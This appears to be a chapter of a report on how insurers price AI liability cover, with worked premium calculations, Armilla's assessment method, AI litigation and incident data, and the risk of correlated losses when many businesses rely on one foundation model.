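Two formulas give the price of a simple policy:

expected payment = claim frequency × average payment per claim, after the deductible and limit

premium = expected payment ÷ (1 − share for expenses and margin)

Claim frequency is the number of claims an insurer expects from one customer in a year. A frequency of 2 percent means about one claim a year for every fifty customers. Expenses include the broker's commission and the cost of assessing the customer. The margin is what the insurers keep for taking the risk.

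Suppose a retailer insures a customer-service chatbot with a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit. The insurers expect a claim in 2 percent of years and think it could be one of three sizes.

| Loss | Chance, if there is a claim | Insurers pay | Chance × payment |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $300,000 | 70% | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| $2 million | 25% | $1.9 million | $475,000 |
| $10 million | 5% | $5 million | $250,000 |

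The last column adds up to an average payment of $865,000 per claim. Two percent of that is $17,300, the expected payment for one year. If 35 percent of the premium goes to expenses and margin, the other 65 percent has to cover the $17,300, so the premium is about $26,600.

If the true frequency is 6 percent, the expected payment triples to $51,900, and the premium should be about $79,800. An insurer that charged $26,600 would be short by $34,600 per customer, or almost $3.5 million a year across 100 similar customers. If the insurer instead assumed 6 percent when the true frequency was 2 percent, it would charge three times too much, and careful businesses would buy elsewhere or go without.

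Waiting for claims to reveal the true frequency could take years. An insurer with 20 such customers would get through a year with no claims about 67 percent of the time if the frequency were 2 percent, and about 29 percent of the time if it were 6 percent. A quiet first year is therefore weak evidence that the price is high enough. (These figures assume that customers' claims are unrelated, which may be wrong if many of them use the same model.)

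The largest losses take even longer to show up. In the example, one customer in a thousand has a $10 million loss in a given year. An insurer with 100 customers would wait ten years, on average, to see one, yet these losses account for 29 percent of the expected payment.

### How Armilla assesses a customer

Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, says the company can price AI risk without years of claims because it can examine the AI itself and "project out the probability of that model failing", as Thaler reported. He said Armilla's earlier tests had produced enough data to estimate the chance of failure and the resulting losses for different uses of AI.

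To decide whether to insure a customer and at what price, Armilla's underwriters start with a technical evaluation and documents about how the customer manages its AI. They add data on lawsuits, incidents and regulation from Armilla's AI Risk Hub.

In the technical evaluation, Armilla compares a system's outputs with answers known to be correct. It also does red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. Armilla's *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025) says the company also looks at the system's design, its training data, the setting in which the customer uses it and the controls around it. For a loan model, this could mean running old applications with known results through the model, comparing its error rates for men and women, and feeding it incomplete or misleading applications.

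It isn't clear how thorough the evaluation is for an ordinary liability policy. When Armilla launched its warranty, it said an assessment took "just a few hours". That may be long enough to put thousands of test questions to a chatbot. For an agent that can spend money, the underwriters also need to know its spending limit and when a person must approve a purchase, which they can't learn by testing its answers.

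Armilla says on its page for partners that it considers, among other things, audits, monitoring records and the maturity of a customer's governance. It says strong governance can lower premiums but doesn't say by how much.

Cyber insurers have already learned how unreliable such documents can be. Joerg Proeve, a consultant and former chief operating officer of a cyber insurance agency, describes the problem in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Applicants used to say they had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but about half the time they had not set it up properly. Insurers began checking only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. Armilla can test at least some of what the customer tells it, which gives it an advantage over an insurer that relies on a questionnaire.

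The lawsuit data come from a database that Armilla launched in October 2025, which covers US cases and enforcement actions. Armilla's staff sort each case by the type of AI, its use, the industry, the kind of plaintiff, the legal argument and the result. An underwriter assessing a hiring tool could look up who has sued over similar tools and why. Armilla (2025) said that combining these records with its tests would help it "quantify, model, and price AI risk".

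Armilla has completed more than 500 evaluations, but it has not published how many of the systems it tested later caused a claim, or whether the ones with poor scores caused more. If it had followed 500 systems for a year after testing them, it would expect about ten claims at a frequency of 2 percent and thirty at 6 percent, a difference large enough to settle the question in the pricing example. Since the company began testing in 2020, some of the systems were probably older prediction models, which fail differently from today's chatbots and agents.

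In an interview for actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance prices, Ramakrishnan said that it takes a lot of data to predict with confidence how a model will fail (Drabik, *Insurance for AI?*). He was asking actuaries to help with that work, which suggests that he did not consider it finished.

### What the 2024 warranty cost

Armilla has not published prices for its liability policy. Its older performance warranty cost 3 to 5 percent of the model's subscription price, plus $10,000 to $20,000 for the assessment, according to 2024 sample terms from One80 Intermediaries.

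For the law firm in the earlier example, which paid $120,000 a year for a model that reviews contracts, the warranty would have cost $3,600 to $6,000. Assuming 35 percent of that went to expenses and margin and every claim led to a full refund, this price range would be consistent with Armilla expecting to refund roughly 2 to 3 percent of customers each year.

If only one customer bought the warranty, the assessment would have cost more than the warranty. But customers of the same model could share one assessment. With fifty customers, a $15,000 assessment comes to $300 each. This suited a software vendor that sold one model to many clients.

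The same assessment would be hard to pay for out of the premium on a small liability policy. In the retailer's case, 35 percent of the $26,600 premium is about $9,300, which has to cover the broker's commission and all other expenses. A $15,000 assessment would cost more than that by itself, so Armilla would have to do a cheaper assessment, charge for it separately or raise the premium. For a company buying the full $25 million, the premium would probably be large enough to cover a detailed test. The small businesses Armilla was targeting in 2025 may therefore get the least thorough assessments. On its page for brokers, Armilla advertises "AI-assisted underwriting" and quicker quotes, which would help keep the cost down.

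A warranty is also much easier to price from tests than liability insurance. Armilla tests the model's accuracy, and the warranty pays if the accuracy falls short, so the test measures almost exactly what the insurers need to predict. The insurers also know the largest possible payment in advance. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* explains that liability is harder to price because courts' treatment of AI is still unclear, and suggests tying the cover to a performance threshold to make the risk easier to measure. Armilla's Model Metric does this for some systems. But the liability policy pays only if an outsider also makes a claim, and insurers can't predict from an accuracy test how often that will happen.

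### Why a failure rate is not a claim rate

Suppose the retailer's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a year, and tests show that it gives a wrong answer in 2 percent of them, or 2,000. If one in 50 of those wrong answers costs a customer money, 40 customers a year lose money. If one in 2,000 of those customers brings a claim large enough to involve the insurers, the claim frequency is 0.02 a year, which is the 2 percent used in the pricing example.

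If three in 2,000 bring a claim, the frequency is 6 percent and the premium should triple, even though the chatbot's test score would be the same. Testing provides only the first number in the calculation, the rate of wrong answers. The others depend on what the chatbot talks about, how the shop handles complaints and whether a lawyer thinks the case is worth taking.

Proeve says he has seen no public demonstration that a test result can predict the frequency and size of losses. He also quotes a June 2026 report in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that current AI evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". These evaluations measure performance in controlled tests rather than in actual use, where losses happen.

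Part of Gallagher Re's criticism is less damaging to Armilla. According to CSIS, Gallagher Re was also concerned that AI companies restrict access to their most advanced models and that models now score so highly on public benchmarks that the results reveal little. When Armilla tests a retailer's chatbot, it can ask about the retailer's own products and refund rules instead of relying on public benchmarks. But even a well-designed test doesn't show how many customers will sue.

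Proeve's other objection is that Armilla's test results aren't independent, because the company that tests the AI also sells the insurance. In its January 2026 release, Armilla described the certification that comes with each policy as "independent". It is independent of the customer, but Armilla earns money when the customer buys a policy. The insurers bear the losses if Armilla approves too many bad systems, and they can end its authority to sell policies. That gives Armilla a reason to test honestly, although it might sell policies for several years before facing any consequences. Proeve would prefer an outside body to supply the evidence, much as a credit rating agency assesses borrowers for lenders.

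A test can also go out of date. If the retailer rents its language model and the supplier updates it in March, a January test no longer describes the chatbot in use. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Fintech & Financial services* recommends continuous monitoring of a system's inputs and outputs for this reason. Armilla's cover requires ongoing assessments of model quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), which summarizes another Gallagher Re report. Armilla could learn from these assessments that a chatbot has become worse, but an insurer usually can't raise the price before renewal unless the contract allows it.

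Testing systems one at a time can miss errors that pass between them. Ramakrishnan gave the actuaries the example of an AI tool that turns a $10,000 insurance claim into $100,000 by adding a zero. If other AI tools then process the payment, each may do its job correctly and still pass the mistake along. An underwriter would need to test the whole process, including any point where a person checks the amount.

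### How courts change the price

A court decision can make a system more expensive to insure even if its performance stays the same. In Mobley v. Workday, job applicants sued the software company Workday, rather than the employers that used its AI screening tools, alleging that the tools discriminated against them. The court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday might be liable as the employers' agent, and it allowed the claims to proceed as a collective action, which thousands of people could join.

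For an insurer of hiring software, that case affects both numbers in the calculation, because more vendors may face claims and each claim may involve far more people. A fairness test from before the decision could still be accurate, but a price based on it would be too low. Armilla discusses the case in its own study and expects lawsuits over individual AI systems to involve more money as a result. It also acknowledges that court records lag behind the technology, since judges are often deciding disputes about systems that companies introduced years earlier.

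Contracts with AI suppliers also affect the cost. An insurer that pays a claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. But OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other suppliers have similar terms. Suppose a retailer pays OpenAI $60,000 a year and its insurers pay $1.9 million after the model gives bad advice. Under those terms, the insurers could recover at most $60,000, even if they proved that OpenAI was at fault.

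Tests can still help rank customers by risk, even when they can't show whether the average frequency is 2 percent or 6 percent. If Armilla tests two similar retailers' chatbots and one makes ten times as many mistakes, Armilla has good reason to charge that retailer more. Ranking matters because the businesses with the riskiest AI have the strongest reason to buy insurance, a problem called adverse selection. An insurer that charged everyone the same price could end up with mostly high-risk customers.

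Most insurers have much less information to work with. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, surveyed 144 people in the market in mid-2025. It reported that their answers about AI mostly reflected opinions rather than data, and that insurers were collecting little information about customers' use of AI. Proeve says that technology errors and omissions insurers typically base the price on a company's revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, even when they add AI cover. Armilla's method is a clear improvement on that, but Ramakrishnan goes further and says that testing lets the company price the risk accurately without a claims history, which is unproven.

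### What the record of lawsuits and incidents shows

Public records of lawsuits and incidents are the nearest substitute for a claims history, but they mostly concern losses other than those Armilla advertises covering. RAND found that 150 of 249 generative AI lawsuits in one database, or 60 percent, were about intellectual property or how developers trained their models. In a separate incident database, 599 of 713 generative AI cases, or 84 percent, involved misinformation or deepfakes, according to Hinton. RAND cautions that the people who run such databases have not confirmed every incident.

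Armilla doesn't name copyright in its six published kinds of loss, although the policy might cover some copyright claims. Deepfakes are also a poor match, since a company deceived by a fake video loses its own money. But a person shown in a fake video might sue the business that sells the video generator.

Without those categories, 99 lawsuits and 114 incidents remain. Some of them will concern AI developers or other matters that have little to do with a retailer's chatbot. Businesses that use AI rather than develop it "barely register" in the figures, according to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). Many of the customers Armilla wants to insure are businesses of this kind.

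Other counts of lawsuits are very different from RAND's.

| Number of cases | What the count includes | Reported by |
|---:|---|---|
| 249 | Generative AI lawsuits in the database RAND examined | Hinton |
| More than 700 | US generative AI lawsuits, 2020 to 2025 | Risk & Insurance |
| About 800 | Consumer lawsuits related to AI against US businesses in 2025 alone | CSIS |
| 189 to 200 | US lawsuits and enforcement actions over any kind of AI since 2012 | Armilla |

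The count of more than 700 comes from Gallagher Re, which found that generative AI lawsuits grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, including rises of 59 percent from 2023 to 2024 and 137 percent from 2024 to 2025. The 978 percent figure is so large partly because the starting number was small. If the cumulative total was a little over 700 in 2025, it was about 65 in 2021.

Gallagher Re's breakdown also differs from RAND's. Of Gallagher Re's cases, 11.9 percent were patent claims, 11.2 percent were copyright claims, and 10.2 percent were claims over privacy and misuse of personal data. Patent and copyright claims together were less than a quarter of the total, while RAND's figure for intellectual property and training is 60 percent. Cases must have been selected or classified differently in the two databases, so an insurer's view of its risk could depend heavily on which one it used.

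Gallagher Re's litigation data came from Testudo, a competitor of Armilla, according to CSIS. Hill and Pocock wrote the Gallagher Re report, *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, in association with MIT and Testudo. Testudo sells insurance against such lawsuits, so it benefits if businesses worry about them. That doesn't make the count wrong, but an outside check would be useful.

Even with a perfect count of lawsuits, an insurer would also need to know how many businesses could have been sued to calculate a claim frequency. If lawsuits rise by 137 percent while the number of businesses using AI doubles, lawsuits per business rise by only about 19 percent. Lawsuit counts also leave out complaints that companies settle before anyone sues, which a liability insurer may have to pay for.

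Counts of incidents have the same weakness. The Stanford AI Index recorded 362 in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2024, according to CSIS. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) reports that the insurance broker WTW found increases of about 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. The similar growth rates are good evidence that reported incidents are increasing, but they don't show how much of the increase comes from wider use of AI or more press attention.

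### Armilla's own study

Armilla analyzed about 200 cases from its database and examined 18 prominent ones in more detail. It found that large companies were bringing more of the lawsuits, cases had spread to many industries, and regulators were taking more action. It also found more class actions and more specific accusations. Prominent cases are likely to involve unusually large companies or sums, so the 18 can't show what a typical claim costs.

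Hallucinations and misrepresentations accounted for 5 percent of the cases, or about ten. False statements by chatbots are central to how Armilla explains its policy, but ten cases are far too few to estimate separate claim rates for banks, shops and software companies. Armilla expects the category to grow considerably, but its insurers have to set prices before they know whether it will.

Another result gives more support to Armilla's method. Over half of the cases included accusations that a company had tested its AI too little or had made deceptive claims about how well it worked. If poor testing often leads to lawsuits, a company that tests well should be a better risk. But these are only accusations, and the study didn't compare the companies that were sued with similar ones that weren't. It also counted inadequate testing and deceptive claims together, and a technical evaluation would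 do little to predict deceptive claims.

The database seems to miss many cases. By mid-October 2025 it had recorded only 14 new filings that year, while the investment research firm Wolfe Research estimated about 800 consumer AI lawsuits against US businesses for all of 2025. Differences in definition probably explain much of the gap, and Armilla noted that its 2025 data were incomplete. But an underwriter who relied on the database would expect far fewer AI lawsuits than one who relied on Wolfe's estimate.

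Some of the largest AI claims are securities lawsuits, which normally fall under directors and officers insurance rather than AI liability insurance. Investors filed 121 securities class actions in the first half of 2026, and 15 of them were linked to AI. Those 15 accounted for almost 75 percent of the alleged losses, according to Relm Insurance's *Risk Wrap 064*. Alana McMullin, the insurance lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, lists securities claims among the main kinds of AI litigation so far, along with intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and consumer protection. Of these, Armilla's published cover best matches the privacy claims.

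The small number of relevant cases could mean that businesses using AI rarely face large claims, in which case a low premium would be enough. It could also mean that the lawsuits are still to come, because a bad decision can take a long time to reach court.

### Known losses compared with the policy's limits

The table applies Armilla's published cover to five cases, assuming a $100,000 deductible and the $5 million per-model limit. CSIS gives the amounts for all but DoNotPay, which appears in Armilla's study. None of these companies is known to have had an Armilla policy.

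| Case | Amount | What a policy like Armilla's might pay |
|---|---:|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot wrongly said that a passenger could claim a bereavement discount after traveling | C$812 | Nothing, unless legal fees exceeded the deductible |
| DoNotPay settled US government accusations of deceptive claims about its AI | $193,000 penalty | At most $93,000 of the penalty, if the policy covered it and the law allowed insurance |
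| Criminals defrauded the engineering firm Arup with a deepfake of its executives | $25 million | Nothing, because Arup lost its own money |
| A plaintiff accused Google's AI search summaries of defamation | $110 million claimed | Up to $5 million, including defense costs |
| Anthropic settled a copyright case over pirated books used in training | $1.5 billion | Probably nothing, unless the policy covered copyright |

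The Google case fits the policy best because Armilla names defamation as a loss it covers. The plaintiff asked for $110 million, but a court could award much less. If the plaintiff won the full amount, the insurers would pay less than 5 percent of it. Anthropic's settlement was 60 times the $25 million aggregate limit, so even full copyright cover would have made little difference.

CSIS argues from four of these cases, all except DoNotPay's, that generative AI has no stable average loss, so any premium is "a guess". It attributes all four losses to AI confidently producing false content. That is true of Air Canada and Google, but Arup was the victim of a fraud, and Anthropic's settlement concerned the books it used to train its models. An insurer could put these cases in separate categories, as Abraham and Sharkey recommend for AI liability in general, and the losses in each would then vary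 less. Even so, the false-content category would include both a C$812 loss and a $110 million claim.

The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, was similarly pessimistic when it assessed generative AI against nine standard conditions for an insurable risk in October 2025. It found that AI failed three outright. CSIS is inconsistent about which three. Its main findings include loss frequency, but its fuller discussion replaces that with average loss size, and the pricing formula requires both.

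A policy limit makes the size of losses much less of a problem for the insurers. In the retailer's example, they pay $5 million whether the largest loss is $10 million or $1.5 billion, so the premium doesn't change, and the retailer bears the rest. If the chance of that largest loss rises from 5 to 15 percent and the chance of the smallest falls from 70 to 60 percent, the premium rises 56 percent, from $26,600 to about $41,400. That is much less than the tripling caused by the mistake about frequency.

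Early cyber insurers also kept their limits low while they had little data. They built up a useful record after large breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax between 2013 and 2017, more than a decade after the first policies. Armilla raised its maximum to $25 million nine months after launching its liability policy, but its limit of $5 million per model is closer to the early cyber insurers' cautious approach.

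## What happens if many customers' AI systems fail at once

Insurers can predict their total claims fairly well when their customers' losses have separate causes. A fire in one shop doesn't normally make a fire more likely in another city, so an insurer that covers thousands of shops can estimate how many will burn each year. AI customers' losses may share a cause, because many businesses build their products on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model rented from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If the supplier releases a faulty update, a bank's chatbot and a retailer's chatbot could start giving wrong answers on the same day.

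### How correlation changes an insurer's risk

Suppose an insurer sells n similar policies, and the yearly loss on each has a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average. The correlation between any two policies, ρ, is 0 if their losses are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The variance of the insurer's total losses, which is the square of their standard deviation, is:

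nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If losses are independent, the formula reduces to nσ². The rest of it comes from the correlation between each policy's losses and those of the n − 1 others, so even a weak correlation matters when there are many policies.

In a hypothetical portfolio of 200 policies, each policy has a 2 percent chance of a $5 million loss in a year. Expected annual losses are 200 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $20 million. With losses measured in millions of dollars, the variance for one policy is 5² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.49.

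| Correlation (ρ) | Variance of total losses | Standard deviation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 98 | $10 million |
| 0.01 | 98 × 2.99 = 293 | $17 million |
| 0.05 | 98 × 10.95 = 1,073 | $33 million |

In this portfolio, even a correlation of 0.05 means that if one customer has a loss, each other customer's chance of a loss that year is 6.9 percent instead of 2 percent.

Selling more policies steadies an insurer's results much less when losses are correlated. If the policies are independent, growing to 2,000 of them reduces the standard deviation from about half of expected losses to 16 percent. At a correlation of 0.05, the same growth reduces it only from 164 percent to 157 percent.

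Suppose that 120 of the 200 customers use the same model, and one fault causes a full loss at each of them. The insurer owes $600 million, or 30 years of expected losses. If losses were independent, the annual total would exceed $50 million only about once in 400 years.

If a fault like this happened once in 350 years on average, it would raise the standard deviation to about $33 million, even if all other losses were independent. The insurer would have a 97 percent chance of not seeing one in its first ten years, so a long run of good results would be weak evidence that the portfolio is safe.

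### How AI losses accumulate

According to Hinton, RAND's researchers name five ways AI losses can accumulate. One is a universal attack, which exploits the same weakness in many AI systems. Another is dependence on a common model or cloud provider, whose failure affects all its customers. AI can also make ordinary cyberattacks faster and more convincing, which could increase losses even at businesses that don't use AI.

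RAND also warns of a "legal shock", a court ruling or enforcement action that exposes many companies to claims over a practice they share. Suppose a court decides that employers break the law if they let AI reject job applicants without human review. Thousands of employers could face claims over past rejections, even though their hiring tools hadn't changed. An insurer couldn't protect itself by choosing customers that use different models, and an accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

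CyberCube approaches the subject by type of event. Laux and colleagues give examples for each of its six event families.

| Event family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The AI's design or training creates legal liability | Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement |
| Output generation failure | The AI gives bad information to a person who acts on it | Deloitte Australia's partial refund for a report with invented citations |
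| Automated decision failure | The AI itself makes a harmful decision | The age discrimination claim against Workday |
| Physical perils | An AI decision causes injury or damage | A $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI or manipulate it | An AI-assisted attack on more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model or a service behind it fails or becomes unavailable | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 |

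Laux and colleagues consider supply chain failures among the most systemic events, because they could affect every user of a model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under pressure from the US government three days after its release, and the model returned on 1 July. Customers had little time to become dependent on it, but the case shows a model can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its performance.

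For Armilla's insurers, a model that goes offline is probably less dangerous than one that stays online and gives wrong answers. A business that loses access to its chatbot mostly loses its own sales and working time, which liability insurance doesn't cover. A faulty chatbot can mislead thousands of people outside the business before anyone notices, and those people can sue. A shared model could cause output and decision failures at many businesses at once, although most examples in the table involve only one company each.

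### Kalinich's argument

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning AI agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. He said it couldn't absorb a mistake by an AI provider that caused a thousand losses at once, which he called a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

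A thousand losses of $500,000 also add up to $500 million, but insurers know more in advance about the single large risk. They agree on a limit for that company and divide it among themselves, so each knows the most it can lose. The thousand smaller losses could fall on policies that many insurers sold separately, and no one may have added up the total. If each loss were $5 million, the total would be $5 billion.

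Insurers cover some correlated losses. A hurricane can damage thousands of houses in one night, and insurers worldwide have paid more than $100 billion for natural disasters in each of several recent years. Leung and colleagues explain why a model failure is harder to insure. Meteorologists can measure the strength of a storm, which is an outside event, and the damage tends to rise with that strength, but there is no similar scale for model failures. An update could make a model slightly worse at most tasks and disastrously wrong about one tax rule, and the cost would depend on which customers used it for tax advice.

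A property insurer can limit how many houses it covers on one coast. Spreading AI policies across regions and industries doesn't protect an insurer enough when customers use nearly identical systems, according to a report quoted by Asia Insurance Review. For example, a hospital in Ohio and a bank in London may use the same language model.

The hypothetical $600 million loss would hurt Armilla's insurers but probably wouldn't ruin them. If Convex carried 20 percent of the risk, as in the earlier example, it would owe $120 million, about 2 percent of its 2025 premiums. The insurers would be in more danger if the same fault also caused claims under their other policies. More than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies, according to an Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) study described by Insurance Business. If the $600 million were only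 the losses outside conventional policies, and losses were divided in the same proportions as exposure, the market's total losses would be more than $6 billion.

Kalinich has applied the same reasoning to the wider economy. He warned a US Senate subcommittee that AI could cause job losses, market volatility and cascading liability claims at the same time, according to Reinsurance News. This scenario is much more speculative than a faulty update, and Aon earns money by advising companies on such risks. But his basic point about correlation follows from the formula, regardless of Aon's interest.

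### Tests of whether a risk is insurable

In 1982 the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Under five of them, losses should happen at random and often enough to estimate, the average and largest losses should be manageable, and customers should not know much more about the risk than the insurer does. The other four concern adequate premiums, acceptable coverage limits, public policy and the law.

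CSIS reports that, in the Geneva Association's assessment, generative AI failed three of these criteria, was under strain on five and passed one. In a summary, the Geneva Association (2025) identifies the main problems as the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry (customers knowing more than insurers).

The Geneva Association (2025) calls these ratings "inherently subjective" in its full report and intends them as a basis for discussion. It also finds older kinds of AI, such as models that classify or predict within a narrow task, relatively insurable, so a credit-scoring model and a general-purpose chatbot could deserve different ratings.

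Leung and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about some generative AI risks by judging each one separately. They combine Berliner's criteria into six tests, one of which is independence.

| Test | Hallucination or drift at one business | Dependence on the same foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen at random | Pass | Pass |
| Insurers can estimate their likelihood and size | Pass | Partly |
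| Losses are independent | Pass | Fail |
| The maximum loss has a bound | Pass | Fail |
| The premium is affordable | Pass | Fail |
| Losses aren't deliberate, and insurance doesn't encourage carelessness | Pass | Pass |

The disagreement arises partly because the sources address different questions. The Geneva Association considers how much harm generative AI could cause, while Leung and colleagues treat the loss from one chatbot as bounded because a policy limit caps it. Their six tests also leave out most of the information problem, since they cover whether insurance encourages carelessness but not whether the customers with the worst AI are the most eager to buy.

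Little loss experience supports the pass for drift. Leung and colleagues mention a companion paper that found no cases caused by drift among 3,054 public AI incidents. Drift may be rare, or businesses may not report it.

Both columns of the table can also describe the same error. If one retailer's chatbot invents a refund rule because the retailer gave it an outdated document, the loss is independent of other customers' losses. If a supplier's update makes hundreds of chatbots invent refund rules, each customer has an ordinary hallucination claim, but the insurer faces hundreds of claims from one cause. A policy that covers hallucinations at each business will therefore cover at least part of a shared failure unless another term excludes it.

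In the invented portfolio, a shared fault could make the premium unaffordable. With independent losses, the portfolio would need about $50 million in capital to meet Lloyd's standard of surviving all but the worst 0.5 percent of outcomes. If the $600 million fault has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the portfolio would need more than $600 million. If investors want 8 percent a year on the extra $550 million, that costs $44 million a year, or $220,000 per policy. With independent losses, the entire premium would be about $154,000, including 35 percent for expenses and margin.

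The estimate is too high for a large insurer, because the capital behind its AI policies also supports property, marine and other business that is unlikely to suffer heavy losses at the same time. A large insurer can sell a modest number of correlated policies at an affordable price. Leung and colleagues' conclusion becomes more convincing as the AI business grows.

The fault's frequency matters just as much. A fault with a one-in-350 chance of occurring falls within the 0.5 percent of outcomes that the capital standard excludes, so the insurer could meet the standard with about $55 million and still face a $600 million loss.

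### Limits and exclusions

Armilla's limits cap what the insurers can lose on each policy. If 120 customers had $25 million limits and no other cap, one fault that affected them all could cost the insurers $3 billion. The $5 million per-model limit would reduce that to $600 million if "model" means the shared language model. If it means each tool a customer builds, customers would have more cover, but the same fault could again cost the insurers $3 billion if each customer claimed for five tools.

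An insurer can go further and exclude events that affect many customers at once. AgentInsured's *Future Proof The Authority Stack* lists Chubb as covering some isolated AI incidents but excluding systemic ones. AgentInsured is a secondary source, so a Chubb customer should check the wording of its own policy.

Such an exclusion would save the insurer in the invented portfolio example $600 million and leave each of the 120 businesses with a $5 million loss. It would also make cover depend on facts a customer can't know when it buys the policy. A retailer might have a valid claim if the fault affected ten companies but not if it affected a hundred.

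A shared event limit would be less severe. If the insurer capped its total payments for losses from one fault at $100 million, each of the 120 customers would receive about $833,000. But the insurer might need months to count the claims before it could pay anyone in full. Leung and colleagues expect limits and exclusions of this kind to appear sooner than a government program. A buyer of Armilla's policy should ask whether the contract contains such a term, because it could matter more than the $25 million limit.

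### Tracking shared models

An insurer that knows which customers share a model can limit how many of them it accepts. If the hypothetical insurer had stopped at 60 customers on one model, the fault would have cost $300 million instead of $600 million. But the insurer would have had to turn business away or find customers using less popular models.

This information is hard to collect. Laux and colleagues note that a scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's model, but can't easily show what the company uses it for. A company that uses it to summarize meetings has much less liability risk than one that lets it approve loans. Questionnaires help, but companies change their AI so quickly that even honest answers are likely to be incomplete or wrong. Laux and colleagues therefore expect insurers to need more frequent access to information from inside a company, with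 its consent.

Armilla examines customers' AI before insuring them, so it is better placed than most insurers to track which models they use. Its chief technology officer, Baiju Devani, has said that AI will cause systemic events at some point, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. But Armilla has not made public how its customers are divided among model providers, so outsiders can't tell whether a fault at one provider would affect a tenth of them or most of them.

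Even a complete list would miss some shared causes of failure. Two different models can rely on the same cloud service or poisoned data source, and a legal shock can affect companies that share no technology. Scenarios can help, since an insurer can estimate what it would owe if a specific event happened tomorrow. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for severe AI risks. The exercise would give regulators an early estimate of insurers' total losses, though it wouldn't provide money to cover them.

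Customers can reduce the risk by keeping a second model ready. This works well for an outage if the backup can handle the work. It helps much less when the main model gives wrong answers that sound confident, because the business has to notice the problem before switching.

### Reinsurance and mutual insurers

Suppose the hypothetical insurer keeps the first $50 million of its yearly losses and buys reinsurance for the next $150 million. If the fault causes $600 million in losses, the reinsurer pays $150 million and the insurer pays the other $450 million. If the reinsurer sold the same cover to ten insurers with similar customers, it could owe $1.5 billion for one fault. According to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Gallagher Re warns that these losses could spread across industries and countries and are hard to model with existing methods. Reinsurers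 may respond by offering less cover or excluding this kind of event.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Leung and colleagues say there is no accepted trigger for an AI catastrophe bond. A bond that pays when a model is offline for 12 hours, for example, would pay nothing if the model stayed online and gave bad advice for a month.

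Businesses could also form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Suppose all 200 businesses in the portfolio belong to one and share losses equally. After the fault, the 120 affected members each receive $5 million, and all 200 members each pay $3 million. Each affected member is $2 million better off than it would be without the mutual, while each of the other 80 is $3 million worse off. If all 200 used the same model, each would receive $5 million and pay $5 million, so the mutual wouldn't reduce any member's loss.

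Leung and colleagues think mutuals are most plausible in industries whose members use AI in similar ways. Similar use would make everyday losses easier to price and let members set common safety standards. But similar businesses are also more likely to use the same model, so the mutual would still need outside cover for a large failure.

Insurers may recover little from the company that supplied the faulty model, because such companies' contracts often cap what they owe. The supplier may also have too little insurance. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is half of the hypothetical portfolio's loss.

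### Government backstops

Governments have intervened before when private insurers couldn't bear correlated losses. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a backstop for nuclear accidents. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993 after Provisional IRA bombings led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002 after the September 11 attacks.

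CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar arrangement for AI but wait for better loss data before putting it into effect. It prefers the nuclear model, Price-Anderson, to TRIA, citing a warning in the AIUC study that TRIA works in practice as a subsidy and may encourage risk-taking. Under Price-Anderson, private cover pays first, then the nuclear industry contributes to a shared layer, and the government stands behind both. AIUC's version for AI would start with about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

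If the $500 million applied to the event as a whole, private insurers would pay $500 million of the hypothetical $600 million loss, the industry fund would pay the other $100 million, and the government would pay nothing. Such a backstop is meant for far larger failures, so Armilla's insurers would still have to manage the kind of loss their own policies are most likely to produce.

It would also be harder to design for AI than for nuclear power. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while a foundation model may be used in millions of business processes. CSIS says the law would have to define a qualifying model failure, set a threshold for total losses and choose an official to certify the event. Without clear rules, insurers and customers could spend years arguing over whether many bad answers were one catastrophe or thousands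 of ordinary mistakes.

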